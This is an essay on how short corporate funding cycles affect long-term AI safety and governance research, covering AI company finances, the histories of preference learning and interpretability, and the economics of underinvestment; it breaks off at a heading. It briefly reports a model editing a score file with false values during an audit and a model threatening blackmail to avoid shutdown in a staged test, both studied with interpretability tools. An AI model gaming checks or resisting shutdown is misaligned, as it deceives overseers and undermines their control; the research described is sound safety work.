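# Long-term research in AI safety and governance under short corporate funding cycles

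## How do AI companies plan and raise money, and over what periods?

Universities, charities and government institutes do research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), but frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, do much of it. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Alphabet, which owns Google; Meta; Microsoft; and xAI, which belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX.

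Technical safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not. One part of it, alignment, concerns whether a system pursues the goals its developers intend. Interpretability researchers study which computations inside a model produce its behaviour. These are hard to identify because a model consists of billions of numbers that no programmer chose. AI governance researchers study the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that shape how people build and use AI.

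AI safety and governance research can take anywhere from weeks to a decade. A project's research horizon is the time from its start to the result that justifies it. The funding cycle is the time between reviews at which a funder or investor can change or withdraw the money. Suppose a team starts work in 2027 on a method for detecting whether a model hides its aims, and can first show in 2034 that the method works. The research horizon is seven years, during which a company that reports to shareholders every quarter will report 28 times. Whether seven years is too long to wait depends partly on AI timelines, the estimates of when AI systems will reach a stated level of capability.

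AI companies plan around four different periods: the intervals between financial reports, between fundraising rounds, and between model releases, and the schedule of payments for computing capacity. These periods differ in length and in what happens to a company that falls short of expectations. People who worry about the mismatch between long-term research and short funding cycles often call the companies' outlook "quarterly", which treats the four periods as one.

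### Financial reports

American rules require publicly traded companies to publish their accounts every three months, though there is a proposal to end this requirement. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have reported this way for many years. SpaceX, along with xAI, joined them in June 2026 through an initial public offering (IPO) that valued SpaceX at about $1.75 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

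Anthropic followed with its own IPO on 19 November 2026. The Tech Portal, a technology news site, described it as the largest IPO on record and put the proceeds at $81.3 billion, or $107.3 billion including a private sale of shares to six technology companies. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of US company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose. Its founders and a trust hold enough votes to overrule the public shareholders.

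OpenAI is still private. It filed for an IPO in June 2026 and planned to list that year, but it now aims for the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which relays Financial Times reporting. A month earlier, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given a similar date, as reported in Kitson's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026).

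Anthropic's recent accounts illustrate what a quarter's figures contain. On 2 November 2026 the company filed an amended prospectus, which sets out its finances for people who might buy its shares. The table combines figures from that filing as reported in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*.

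| Anthropic | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Operating result | profit of $974 million | loss of $567 million |
| Net loss | $66.3 billion | $23.29 billion |

The operating result is revenue minus the cost of running the business, including research. The net loss matters less here, although it looks much worse, because it mainly reflects accounting charges on bonds that convert into Anthropic shares. Those charges grow when the company's valuation rises.

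Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in three months, but its operating profit turned into a loss. The company gave two main reasons. It had spent $5.0 billion on computing capacity under short-term commitments, which cost much more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts, and it had booked $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss as $895 billion computing commitments raise IPO concerns*, and customers wanted more than it had booked. Part of the loss in the summer of 2026 therefore came from a guess about demand that the company had made a year or more earlier.

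Under US accounting rules, a company generally deducts the cost of research from profit when it spends the money, regardless of when the findings arrive. A seven-year safety programme would therefore lower reported profit for 28 quarters in a row before it produced any findings.

Shareholders can review a company's results each quarter, but they cannot withdraw the money it has raised. An investor who dislikes the results can sell, but the shares go to another investor and the company keeps the cash. The pressure on the company is indirect. A lower share price means that the next sale of shares raises less, and that shares promised to staff are worth less to them.

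### Fundraising rounds

A private company raises money in rounds, each at a negotiated valuation, and investors can refuse to take part. This is the funding cycle in the strict sense, and at Anthropic it has been short. Anthropic raised $3.5 billion in March 2025 at a valuation of $61.5 billion and $13 billion in September 2025 at $183 billion, according to company announcements collected in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The next round, in February 2026, valued the company at $380 billion, as Hindustan Times reported. In late May it raised another $65 billion at $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). The stock-market listing followed in November. The gaps between these dates range from about three and a half months to six.

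Anthropic's cash figures indicate that it could have kept working without satisfying investors twice a year. At the end of June 2026 the company held $112.4 billion in cash, or 80% of the $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the original prospectus, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company has spent very little of its investors' money, and puts its cash flow for the first half of the year at plus $3.9 billion. A failed funding round in 2026 would have hurt Anthropic's plans for growth, but it would hardly have forced the company to close a research team.

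OpenAI's finances are tighter. It expected to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to a report by The Information, a technology publication, relayed in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). In March 2026 it closed a $122 billion funding round at a valuation of $852 billion, according to finanzen.at's *OpenAI-IPO auf wackligem Fundament* (2026). Six months later it was seeking $30 billion more at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors showed less interest than it had hoped, so it cut the target to at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and gave them more time. The round was still open at the start of December.

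The same episode shows that staying private only partly shields a company from scrutiny of its quarterly figures. OpenAI's operating loss in its latest quarter was about $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million at Anthropic, and Exame connects that gap with investors' view that the two companies should not have such similar valuations. *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported that Anthropic, too, was giving its backers quarterly revenue figures before it listed. A listing makes such figures public and compulsory, but large private investors were already asking for them.

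Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft pay for AI largely out of the profits of their other businesses and can also borrow, so they do not depend on rounds of this kind. For a safety team inside one of them, the funding cycle is the company's budget process, which outsiders learn very little about.

### Model releases

Every frontier developer, listed or private, also works towards its next model release. Releases have no fixed interval, but lately they have come weeks or a few months apart. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5 in July. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic also suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in June, and restored it in early July after reworking the models' safeguards.

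A weak release can affect a company's financial results almost immediately. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to the poor reception of several of its Opus models and to the strength of Astra, a competing model from OpenAI, though he also mentions claims that customers use less AI over the summer. He interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up AI development, and that it will not slow down alone. If he is right, competitors set the pace of releases at least as much as shareholders do, and even a company with perfectly patient shareholders would face pressure to release models quickly.

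Releases create demand for the safety work they depend on. The company could not give customers access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 again until the safeguards worked, so it had a commercial reason to finish them quickly. Release dates don't create the same pressure to finish a study that will matter for models seven years from now, and both kinds of work may well need the same researchers.

### Payments for computing capacity

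Developers train and run their models on specialised chips in large data centres, and they call this computing capacity "compute". Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft own much of their compute, while Anthropic rents most of what it uses. Anthropic's contracts include both the shortest and the longest periods discussed in this section.

The shortest period is the monthly billing cycle. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, as Hindustan Times reported from the October prospectus. Anthropic expected SpaceX to deliver all the capacity in December 2026, after which the bill would be about $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year. SpaceX also owns a rival developer. An earlier, smaller version of the deal, from May 2026, had a nominal term of three years, but either side could leave at 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital, an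 investment site.

Anthropic reported about $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments in its amended prospectus, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. About $69.8 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on that date, almost twice the year's payments. But the payments are slightly larger than a full year of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and Anthropic also has salaries and other costs to meet, so it is counting on growth. Two investors quoted in The Standard said they would watch when the payments begin and how revenue grows relative to them.

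These bills affect research because, in a bad year, Anthropic cannot easily shrink a signed lease but can postpone an experiment or reassign a team. Research also competes with customers for compute. When customers want more capacity than the company has, as they did in the third quarter of 2026, every chip running a safety experiment could be used to earn revenue instead. A company can guard against these pressures with a ring-fenced budget, meaning money or compute reserved for one purpose that managers cannot move elsewhere at will.

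Some of the contracts last a decade or more. Anthropic expects to incur roughly $447.5 billion of its commitments before the end of 2030 and the rest, about half of the total, in later years. It has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and it has taken a 20-year lease on a data-centre site in Kentucky.

### The claim to test

The claim is that these four periods reduce the amount of research that takes a long time to produce results. If so, this is short-termism: giving up a larger later gain for a smaller early one because of pressure for early results. *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, published by the consultancy Forrester before the listing, made a similar argument about products. It predicted that the listing would force Anthropic to choose between its plans for innovation, perhaps at a loss, and results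 for its new investors. Anthropic has not been public long enough for anyone to check this prediction.

The Amazon contract counts against the simplest form of the claim, because managers who commit $110 billion over ten years can look beyond the next report. Investors who paid $83 a share after reading about such commitments were willing to let them. But the return on compute is easy to see. Customers were already asking for more than Anthropic could supply, and they pay when it supplies more.

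A company that pays for safety research often captures only a small share of the benefit. A reliable way to detect a model that hides its aims, for example, would also benefit the public and any rival that copied the method. Economists call the share of a research result's total benefit that the paying organisation can capture its appropriability. Where that share is small, a company may neglect the research even if its shareholders are happy to wait twenty years for returns. Finding little long-term safety research inside AI companies would therefore not be enough to show that short funding cycles are the cause. That would also require evidence that companies under less pressure for early results, with about as much to gain from the research, do more of it.

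## Which safety and governance questions need five to ten years of work?

A short funding cycle can harm only research that takes longer than the cycle. The potential harm depends on how much safety and governance research takes that long, and why.

Some work is slow only because few people do it. Five people might need two years to check whether a model gives dangerous medical advice in 100 languages, but a hundred people could finish in about five weeks, because nobody has to wait for anyone else. Researchers call this parallel work, and money speeds it up. The Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), received more than 800 applications in its first round and backed 60 of them, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The fund had £27 million in total. Many of the rejected proposals may have been weak, but with twice the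 money it could probably have started more projects that year.

Other work is serial, meaning each step needs the result of the step before. In a programme of 100 tasks that each take one person a year, 90 might be independent and ten might form a chain. Ten people could finish the programme in ten years. Ninety-one people would finish the independent tasks in the first year, but the chain would still take ten years.

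Money can slightly speed up research whose steps must be done in order. A funder can pay several teams to attempt the same step, so that one failure doesn't hold everything up, or buy more compute so that each experiment runs faster. But each step still has to wait for the results of the one before it. Epoch AI argues that such limits could slow progress even after AI systems take over the research.

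Some studies have to wait for long-term effects to appear rather than for other researchers to finish their work. For example, nobody can measure how using an AI assistant for five years affects people's skills until some people have done so.

The difference matters most when a company cuts a budget. A company that halves a parallel programme still gets roughly half the results, but one that stops a ten-step chain after five steps may get nothing it can use, unless the early steps were useful by themselves. Two lines of technical research have run long enough to show this in practice.

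### Learning from human preferences

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to get more of it. This works well for games, where the score is the reward, but badly for a task like "write a helpful answer", because nobody can write down a formula for helpfulness.

One solution is to let people judge the results. Researchers were training simple agents on human feedback by 2009, but a large neural network needs thousands of hours of practice, and paying a person to watch all of it was too expensive. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that needs far less human time. A person compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair. A second network, the reward model, was trained to predict these choices. If it gives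 clips A and B total scores of a and b, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). The agent then learned from the reward model's scores, so the person only had to judge a small sample of what it did.

People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Most of the tasks, which involved Atari games and simulated robots, took between half an hour and five hours of their time. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback. The method had no commercial use yet, but researchers now knew that human judgement could steer a large network with a manageable amount of people's time.

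OpenAI's researchers wanted to apply the method to language models next, and Christiano had hoped to have a version by the first half of 2018. An early attempt in 2017 used an older kind of language model and didn't look promising enough to expand. The team finished its first project applying the method to language models in 2019. By 2020 OpenAI had used it to train models to continue a text in a given style and to summarise documents. These tasks were closer to what a customer might want, but they were still narrow.

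The step to general use came in March 2022 with *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. The team hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and rank the model's own answers to prompts, most of which came from OpenAI's customers. They trained a reward model on ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, then used it to train GPT-3. The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It was no less biased on the tests they used, and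 it still made simple mistakes.

OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for its business customers in early 2022 and released ChatGPT, trained with a similar method, that November. The research therefore took about five years to reach products, counting from the 2017 paper, or about thirteen, counting from the experiments of 2009.

More money would have only partly shortened the five years that preference learning took. It could have paid for more staff and more rankings in 2018, but the method needed language models good enough to be worth correcting, and those came from separate research OpenAI was doing at the same time. Each step produced a paper that a manager could read and judge, and the last steps produced something customers would pay for, so research like this can survive a short funding cycle better than its total length suggests.

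It also left open the harder question of how to supervise a model whose work people can't judge. As Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge, the procedure fits a model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers. If the model writes a proof or a large program that its raters can't follow, the method rewards whatever looks right to them. Researchers are still working on this problem nine years after the 2017 paper.

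### Looking inside the model

Interpretability has taken longer and has been used less so far. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei dates the first period of the work to 2014–2020. He heads Anthropic, which has made interpretability central to its research, so he is both well informed and an interested party.

In that period Chris Olah and his colleagues, first at Google and then at OpenAI, studied networks that recognise images. They found that some of the small units in these networks, called neurons, responded to wheels and others to cars. By 2020 they could trace some of the connections between neurons, which they called circuits. A car neuron, for example, became active when wheel neurons were active for the lower part of the picture. Nobody could use this to make a product safer, but it gave many experts reason to doubt their assumption that neural networks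 were impossible to understand from the inside.

Olah, Amodei and others founded Anthropic in 2021 and turned to language models. They soon found circuits that copied text and continued patterns. They also found that most neurons made no sense individually, because each one helped represent many unrelated words and ideas. Researchers call this superposition. It lets a network store more concepts than it has neurons, but it slowed the field for a while.

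Researchers got around this problem with the sparse autoencoder, a tool from signal processing. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activity of the neurons as a combination of a few entries from a very long list. Many of the entries, called features, match ideas a person can recognise. Anthropic and other groups applied the tool to small language models in 2023. In 2024 Anthropic used it to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, though Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. The best-known use was a demonstration in which researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations.

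By early 2025 researchers could trace some chains of features. When they asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they could see "Dallas" activate "Texas", and then "Texas" and "capital" activate "Austin". In a first test of practical value at about the same time, one Anthropic team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams tried to identify it. More than one succeeded, including some that had used interpretability tools. This is encouraging, although the teams knew there was a flaw to find.

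The newest step is the Jacobian lens, a technique that Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A language model processes text in a series of layers. The researchers measured how a small change in the activity at a given layer alters what the model is likely to write, either immediately or later in the text, and averaged this effect over a thousand prompts. They used that average to translate the activity at any moment into a ranked list of words the model is disposed to use, whether or not it writes them. They could also change the activity and observe the effect. In one example, from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a model had to give the number of legs of "the animal that spins webs". "Spider" appeared on the list, and when the researchers replaced it with "ant", the model answered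 6.

The lens has a more direct safety use than anything before it. In a scenario from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score and edited the score file instead. While it typed the false values, the lens showed the word "manipulation". In models the researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud" even when the output looked normal. An outside walkthrough, Hugging Face's *J-Space*, reproduced a small example on an open model. But the lens mainly picks up concepts that fit into a single token, usually a word or part of one, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues call it an imperfect tool. Finding a suspicious word after learning what the model did is also much easier than certifying that a model has no hidden aims.

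Amodei said in 2025 that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also gave Anthropic a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. The 2026 results are progress towards that goal, but they don't demonstrate a detector of known reliability. Some people in the field doubt that interpretability will ever provide one on its own. If Amodei is right, this line of research will have taken 16 to 21 years from its start in 2014.

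How much of that time was serial is debatable. Researchers had to notice superposition before they could look for a way round it. But the tool that worked already existed in another field, and more than one group found it at about the same time, so a larger group of researchers might well have found it sooner. Some steps could also have come in a different order, since the Jacobian lens refines an older and simpler technique, the logit lens, and its calculation doesn't require a sparse autoencoder. Amodei argues that academics could do much of the work without huge amounts of compute. A shortage of people probably caused a good part of the delay in interpretability.

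### What theorists would have to prove

Both lines of research rely on experiments. Researchers find methods that work on today's models and hope they will work on the next ones, while theorists want a reason to expect that they will.

Resolution, a new nonprofit, wants to supply such reasons. Its founders are researchers from the UK AISI and from Timaeus, a group that works on learning theory. One of its aims is an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level given enough training and data.

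Debate is a good example of this work. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, proposed the training method with two colleagues in 2018. Two AI systems argue about a question, and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that the judge can spot a bad argument with the opposing system's help, even when the question is too hard for the judge alone.

A proof that debate is safe would have to show that the winning strategy is honest, so that a debater can't do better by misleading the judge. It would also have to show that training leads the systems to that strategy, and how much training is enough, since "large enough" could mean more than is practical. Finally, its assumptions would have to be close enough to the truth for real neural networks. Theory is weakest on this last part. According to Resolution, guarantees of this kind exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for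 neural networks, which all the leading models are. Resolution plans to assume certain things about training, prove what follows, and then try to make real training resemble the assumptions, rather than prove the guarantees for neural networks.

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book, might help with that gap. Different settings of a network's parameters can produce exactly the same behaviour, and the theory uses this to explain which solutions a network settles on as it sees more data. Timaeus has applied it to models with around a billion parameters. Developers could use the theory to work out when to intervene during training, but they would need another method, such as debate, to decide what behaviour to aim for.

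This work is more sequential than interpretability, because a theorem must be stated before anyone can test its assumptions. Researchers can still develop several theories in parallel, and Resolution plans to pursue many of them, accepting that all could fail. It also says that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how developers train their largest models, so there is no completed example from which to estimate how long the work takes. Resolution is trying to raise at least $100 million and has an interest in describing the companies' own research as insufficient, but admitting that nonprofits have not had this effect doesn't serve that interest.

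### Standards, treaties and studies of people

Much governance research is slow for reasons that have little to do with how hard the ideas are.

A technical standard is an agreed document that gives organisations a common way to do something, such as test a product. The International Organization for Standardization, which publishes many of them, says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. A committee of experts writes a draft, national members send objections, the committee revises the draft, and the members vote. The vote on a full draft alone takes twelve weeks. A bigger committee would not be faster, because it would still have to address the objections to one draft in the next, and more members would probably have more objections. The European Commission gave Europe's standards bodies about two years, from May 2023 to April 2025, to write standards for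 the EU's AI law, and they missed the deadline.

Writing a standard takes three years, which is below the five-to-ten-year range, but a committee can't standardise a test for hidden aims until researchers have one that works. If developing that test takes another five years, companies and regulators would wait about eight years for the standard.

Methods for verifying international agreements on AI take longer to develop. If governments agreed to limit the training of very powerful models, each would want to check that the others complied. Inspectors would have to know where large numbers of AI chips were and what the chips were computing, without learning military or commercial secrets, and their methods would have to work even if a government tried to cheat. Developing these methods means building equipment, letting hostile experts attack it, fixing it, and persuading rival states to trust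 the result.

The best-documented precedent is the treaty banning all nuclear test explosions. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of scientists to work out how a worldwide network of seismic stations could tell a secret test from an earthquake. The group ran large international trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995, and the treaty opened for signature in 1996, twenty years after the group began. Some of the delay was political, because the main powers didn't want a complete ban for much of the Cold War, and formal negotiations started only in 1994. Once governments wanted a treaty, they agreed on one in under three years, partly because the scientists had already spent eighteen years preparing. A funder that demanded a signed agreement within five years would have closed the group in 1981.

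Studies that follow workers or users over years can't finish until the effects they measure have occurred. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, 1993) used Pennsylvania earnings records from 1974 to 1986 and found that long-serving workers who left struggling firms had long-term earnings losses of about 25% a year. A study that stopped after one year couldn't have shown whether the losses would last. The three economists didn't have to wait thirteen years for the data, because the state had already been collecting it. The same approach could work for AI. Governments and companies can start keeping the right records now, at little cost, and leave the analysis to whoever has the money later.

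When the records don't exist, researchers have to recruit people, and many never start these studies. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. The researchers rated lack of time as the biggest barrier to studies of people, ahead of lack of funding. One interviewee said that a study in a real setting might take ten times as long and produce a smaller sample. AI companies also update their models so often that a study of people using one may describe a product that no longer exists when the results come out. Long studies therefore need questions that outlast a single model, such as whether people lose a skill once they stop practising it.

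### How much of the field needs this long?

One objection is that most useful safety work doesn't take this long. Developers run evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it tends to behave. They also pay people to attack a model and find its weaknesses, known as red-teaming, and then fix what those people find. Anthropic's repair of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 safeguards took only weeks. An interviewee of Bo and colleagues said that a researcher can build a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, and get a good result in a few months. Short projects also have a scientific advantage, because people find out quickly when they are wrong, while a theorist can be wrong for ten years.

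A field that did only long-term work would be useless to anyone using a model today, but short-term work depends on methods that took years to develop. An auditor can read the output of the Jacobian lens in minutes because researchers spent more than a decade learning how to look inside networks. Without such methods, short tests can also mislead. Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged situation where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, and the model never did. The lens showed that the model had internally represented the situation as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed those patterns and repeated the test, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. An evaluation that took an afternoon would have been falsely reassuring, and nobody could have corrected it this way with the tools of 2020.

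Nobody seems to have measured what share of the field's work has to be long-term, but it probably involves a minority of researchers. Work whose steps must be done in order can't absorb many people at once. The 2017 paper on preferences had six authors and the 2022 paper had twenty. Resolution, which says no large organisation for alignment theory exists yet, wants only 40 to 80 staff within two years. Between a tenth and a quarter of the field's researchers seems reasonable for theory, verification, long studies of people and the slower parts of interpretability together, but this is only a guess.

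The share is much larger when counted by questions. Among the most important questions in the field are how to supervise a system whose work people can't judge, how to rule out hidden aims, how rival governments could check each other's promises, and how a decade of AI affects people's jobs and skills. No team is likely to settle any of these in a few months, but most can still advance through projects of a year or two that each produce something worth reading. That requires someone to keep funding successive projects, including in years when there is nothing to sell.

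## Why might a company underfund research that pays off late?

Suppose a safety project costs $100 million now and brings benefits worth $400 million in year eight. To compare the two sums, a company divides the later one by (1 + r)⁸, where r is the annual return it demands on its money. At 10%, the benefits are worth about $187 million today, so a company that received all of them would fund the project. At 25%, they are worth about $67 million, so it would not.

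But the company may not receive all of the benefits. If it captures 40% and the rest goes to the public and to rivals, it gets $160 million in year eight, which is worth about $75 million today even at a 10% discount rate.

| Value today, in $ million | Company demands 10% a year | Company demands 25% a year |
|---|---|---|
| It captures all the benefits | 187 | 67 |
| It captures 40% of them | 75 | 27 |

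Patience alone is therefore not enough to make the project worth funding. A company that captures 40% of the benefits would have to accept a return of about 6% a year, which is very low for research, given its risk. A low share also hurts slow projects most. If the company requires a return of 10% a year and captures 40% of the benefits, this project is worth paying for only if the benefits arrive within about five years.

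Economists have several explanations for why a company might demand too high a return or capture too small a share, and the remedies differ.

### Benefits that go to other people

Two economists at the RAND Corporation, Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow, made the classic argument that a company captures only part of the value of its research. Nelson's 1959 article dealt with basic science, and Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) was more general. Arrow treated research as the production of information, which is hard to sell. Buyers can't judge what a finding is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have no need to pay. The first buyer can pass it on at almost no cost. Anyone who uses it in a product reveals part of it, and employees take it with them when they change jobs.

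Patents let a company charge for only some of the benefits of its research. If tests show that a certain metal resists heat, the finding is useful to everyone who needs such a metal and also to the next inventor, who now knows to test similar metals. Arrow doubted that any law could make all of these people pay, and concluded that a market economy would very likely spend too little on invention.

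Slow research is particularly likely to benefit competitors, because staff have more time to leave and rivals have more time to read the papers. For example, Google and OpenAI paid for Chris Olah's early interpretability work, and Anthropic, a competitor he later co-founded, built on it. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) describes how each new piece of knowledge can be combined with many others, so the return on research probably rises as knowledge accumulates. This is good for society, but much of the extra return goes to whoever combines the knowledge.

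Safety research also protects people who never bought anything from the company. Rivals benefit even if they don't copy the method, because an accident at one developer can damage the others' reputation and sales. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 American nuclear accident, would hurt the whole industry.

A company can raise its share of the benefits from research by keeping results secret. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post whose author calls parts of it speculative, suggests that a company might do this to be known as the only safe developer or to be ready before its rivals when regulation tightens. The post also cites a 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. But its author thinks most safety work probably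 goes unpublished for more ordinary reasons, such as the time publishing takes or results that are only small improvements, and two Anthropic researchers described considerable freedom to publish. Hoarding results gives companies more reason to pay for research, but the public benefits less because rivals release models without the method or spend money rediscovering it.

Arrow also worried about risk. Nobody can insure a research project against failure, because the insurance would weaken the researchers' reasons to succeed. The best a private company can do is run many projects, each small compared with its income, so that the successes pay for the failures. The largest developers can afford this. But the $400 million in the example is a guess, and for some research nobody can make even a guess. Nelson (2006) writes in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*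 that both early papers underestimated this problem, since researchers often don't imagine the path their work will take, let alone know its odds.

When companies underfund research, the usual remedy is for someone else to pay. Nelson thinks universities and public laboratories are generally better places for basic research because they have more reason to make their findings fully public. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) acknowledges serious theoretical objections to public subsidies but keeps the presumption that markets alone will underfund research.

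### Why managers might cut good projects to please investors

The best-known theory of short-termism has to explain why managers who care about the share price would cut a good long-term project. Investors should bid up the share price when they hear of such a project. As *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains, even a shareholder who sells next week would then profit from an investment that pays off in ten years.

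Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, argues that companies may underfund such research because investors can't see everything managers cut. In his model, a company's underlying earnings have a lasting part, which drifts over time, and a temporary part, which is luck. Investors see only the total and use it to forecast future earnings. Managers can secretly raise this year's figure by "borrowing" from next year's, for example by cutting spending that would have paid off later. Each extra dollar they borrow costs more in future earnings than the last, because they have to give up increasingly good projects.

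Managers also care about today's share price because they may plan to sell shares, or the company may need to issue new ones. Suppose investors can earn 10% a year elsewhere and raise their forecast for every future year by 20 cents for each extra dollar of earnings. Those 20 cents a year are worth $2 today, so each dollar of earnings borrowed from future years adds $2 to the company's market value.

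A manager who borrows a dollar gains the dollar itself plus 5% of that $2, or $1.10 in total. The cost falls next year, on the 95% of shares the manager keeps. In Stein's notation, managers keep borrowing until the cost of the last dollar, c′(b), satisfies

c′(b) = [(1 + r) / (1 − π)] × [1 + πα₀ / r]

where π is the fraction of shares sold and α₀ is the weight investors put on current earnings. With these numbers it comes to about $1.27. Managers who should accept any project that returns more than 10% now reject everything below 27%. Stein's managers borrow only from the following year, so the formula doesn't directly value an eight-year project, but at 27% a year the one in the example would be worth less than $60 million.

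Investors allow for this borrowing when they value the company. If they know that managers borrow $10 million from the next year's earnings every year, and that doing so lowers those earnings by $12 million, they can correct the reported figures. In a typical year the company reports $2 million less than its underlying earnings, and investors add the $2 million back. The share price is accurate, but shareholders still lose $2 million a year and get nothing in return.

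But if a manager stopped borrowing, the company's market value would fall by $20 million. That year the company would still bear the $12 million cost of last year's borrowing, with no new borrowing to offset it. Investors would assume it had borrowed as usual, so they would add back only $2 million and conclude that the business was $10 million weaker than it really was. And if investors expected no borrowing, managers could gain by starting. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and the result is worse than if they could trust each other.

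The theory depends on managers caring about today's share price and on investors being unable to see the sacrifice. Investors can easily see a new data centre, which may be why companies can commit so much money to compute. Companies also report research spending separately, but usually as a total. If managers moved researchers from a seven-year safety programme to the next product, that total might not change.

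Stein expected less of this pressure at young companies, because their current earnings are a poor guide to their future. He quotes a joke among analysts of high-tech start-ups: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." Anthropic had an operating profit in one quarter of 2026 and a loss in the next, so its investors probably learn more from revenue growth. But the same pressure applies to any figure that investors use for forecasts. If they watch revenue, managers have a reason to take chips from a safety team and use them to serve customers.

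A company with ample cash faces less pressure because it can avoid selling shares when the price is low. On this reasoning, a bad quarter was a greater risk to OpenAI, which was still trying to raise money in December 2026, than to Anthropic. Companies could also tell investors what they spend on long-term safety, so that cuts become visible, or put the research in a separate organisation. Analog Devices, an American chip maker, did something similar in the early 1980s by investing in small technology firms whose losses didn't appear in its own accounts. An accounting change in 1985 brought those losses into its accounts, and its yearly investment in such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its in-house research budget kept growing. One company's experience can't prove the theory, and Stein presents it only as suggestive.

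Other economists think pressure from investors does more good than harm. Michael Jensen argued that managers like to spend money on projects that benefit them, and that the threat of a falling share price or a takeover stops them. A safety team that has produced nothing for six years may be close to a breakthrough or wasting money, and outsiders will struggle to tell which. Stein accepts that managers' freedom has costs as well as benefits, but he disputes the assumption that investors who can't see inside a company will cut only the bad projects.

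### Losing the market before the research pays off

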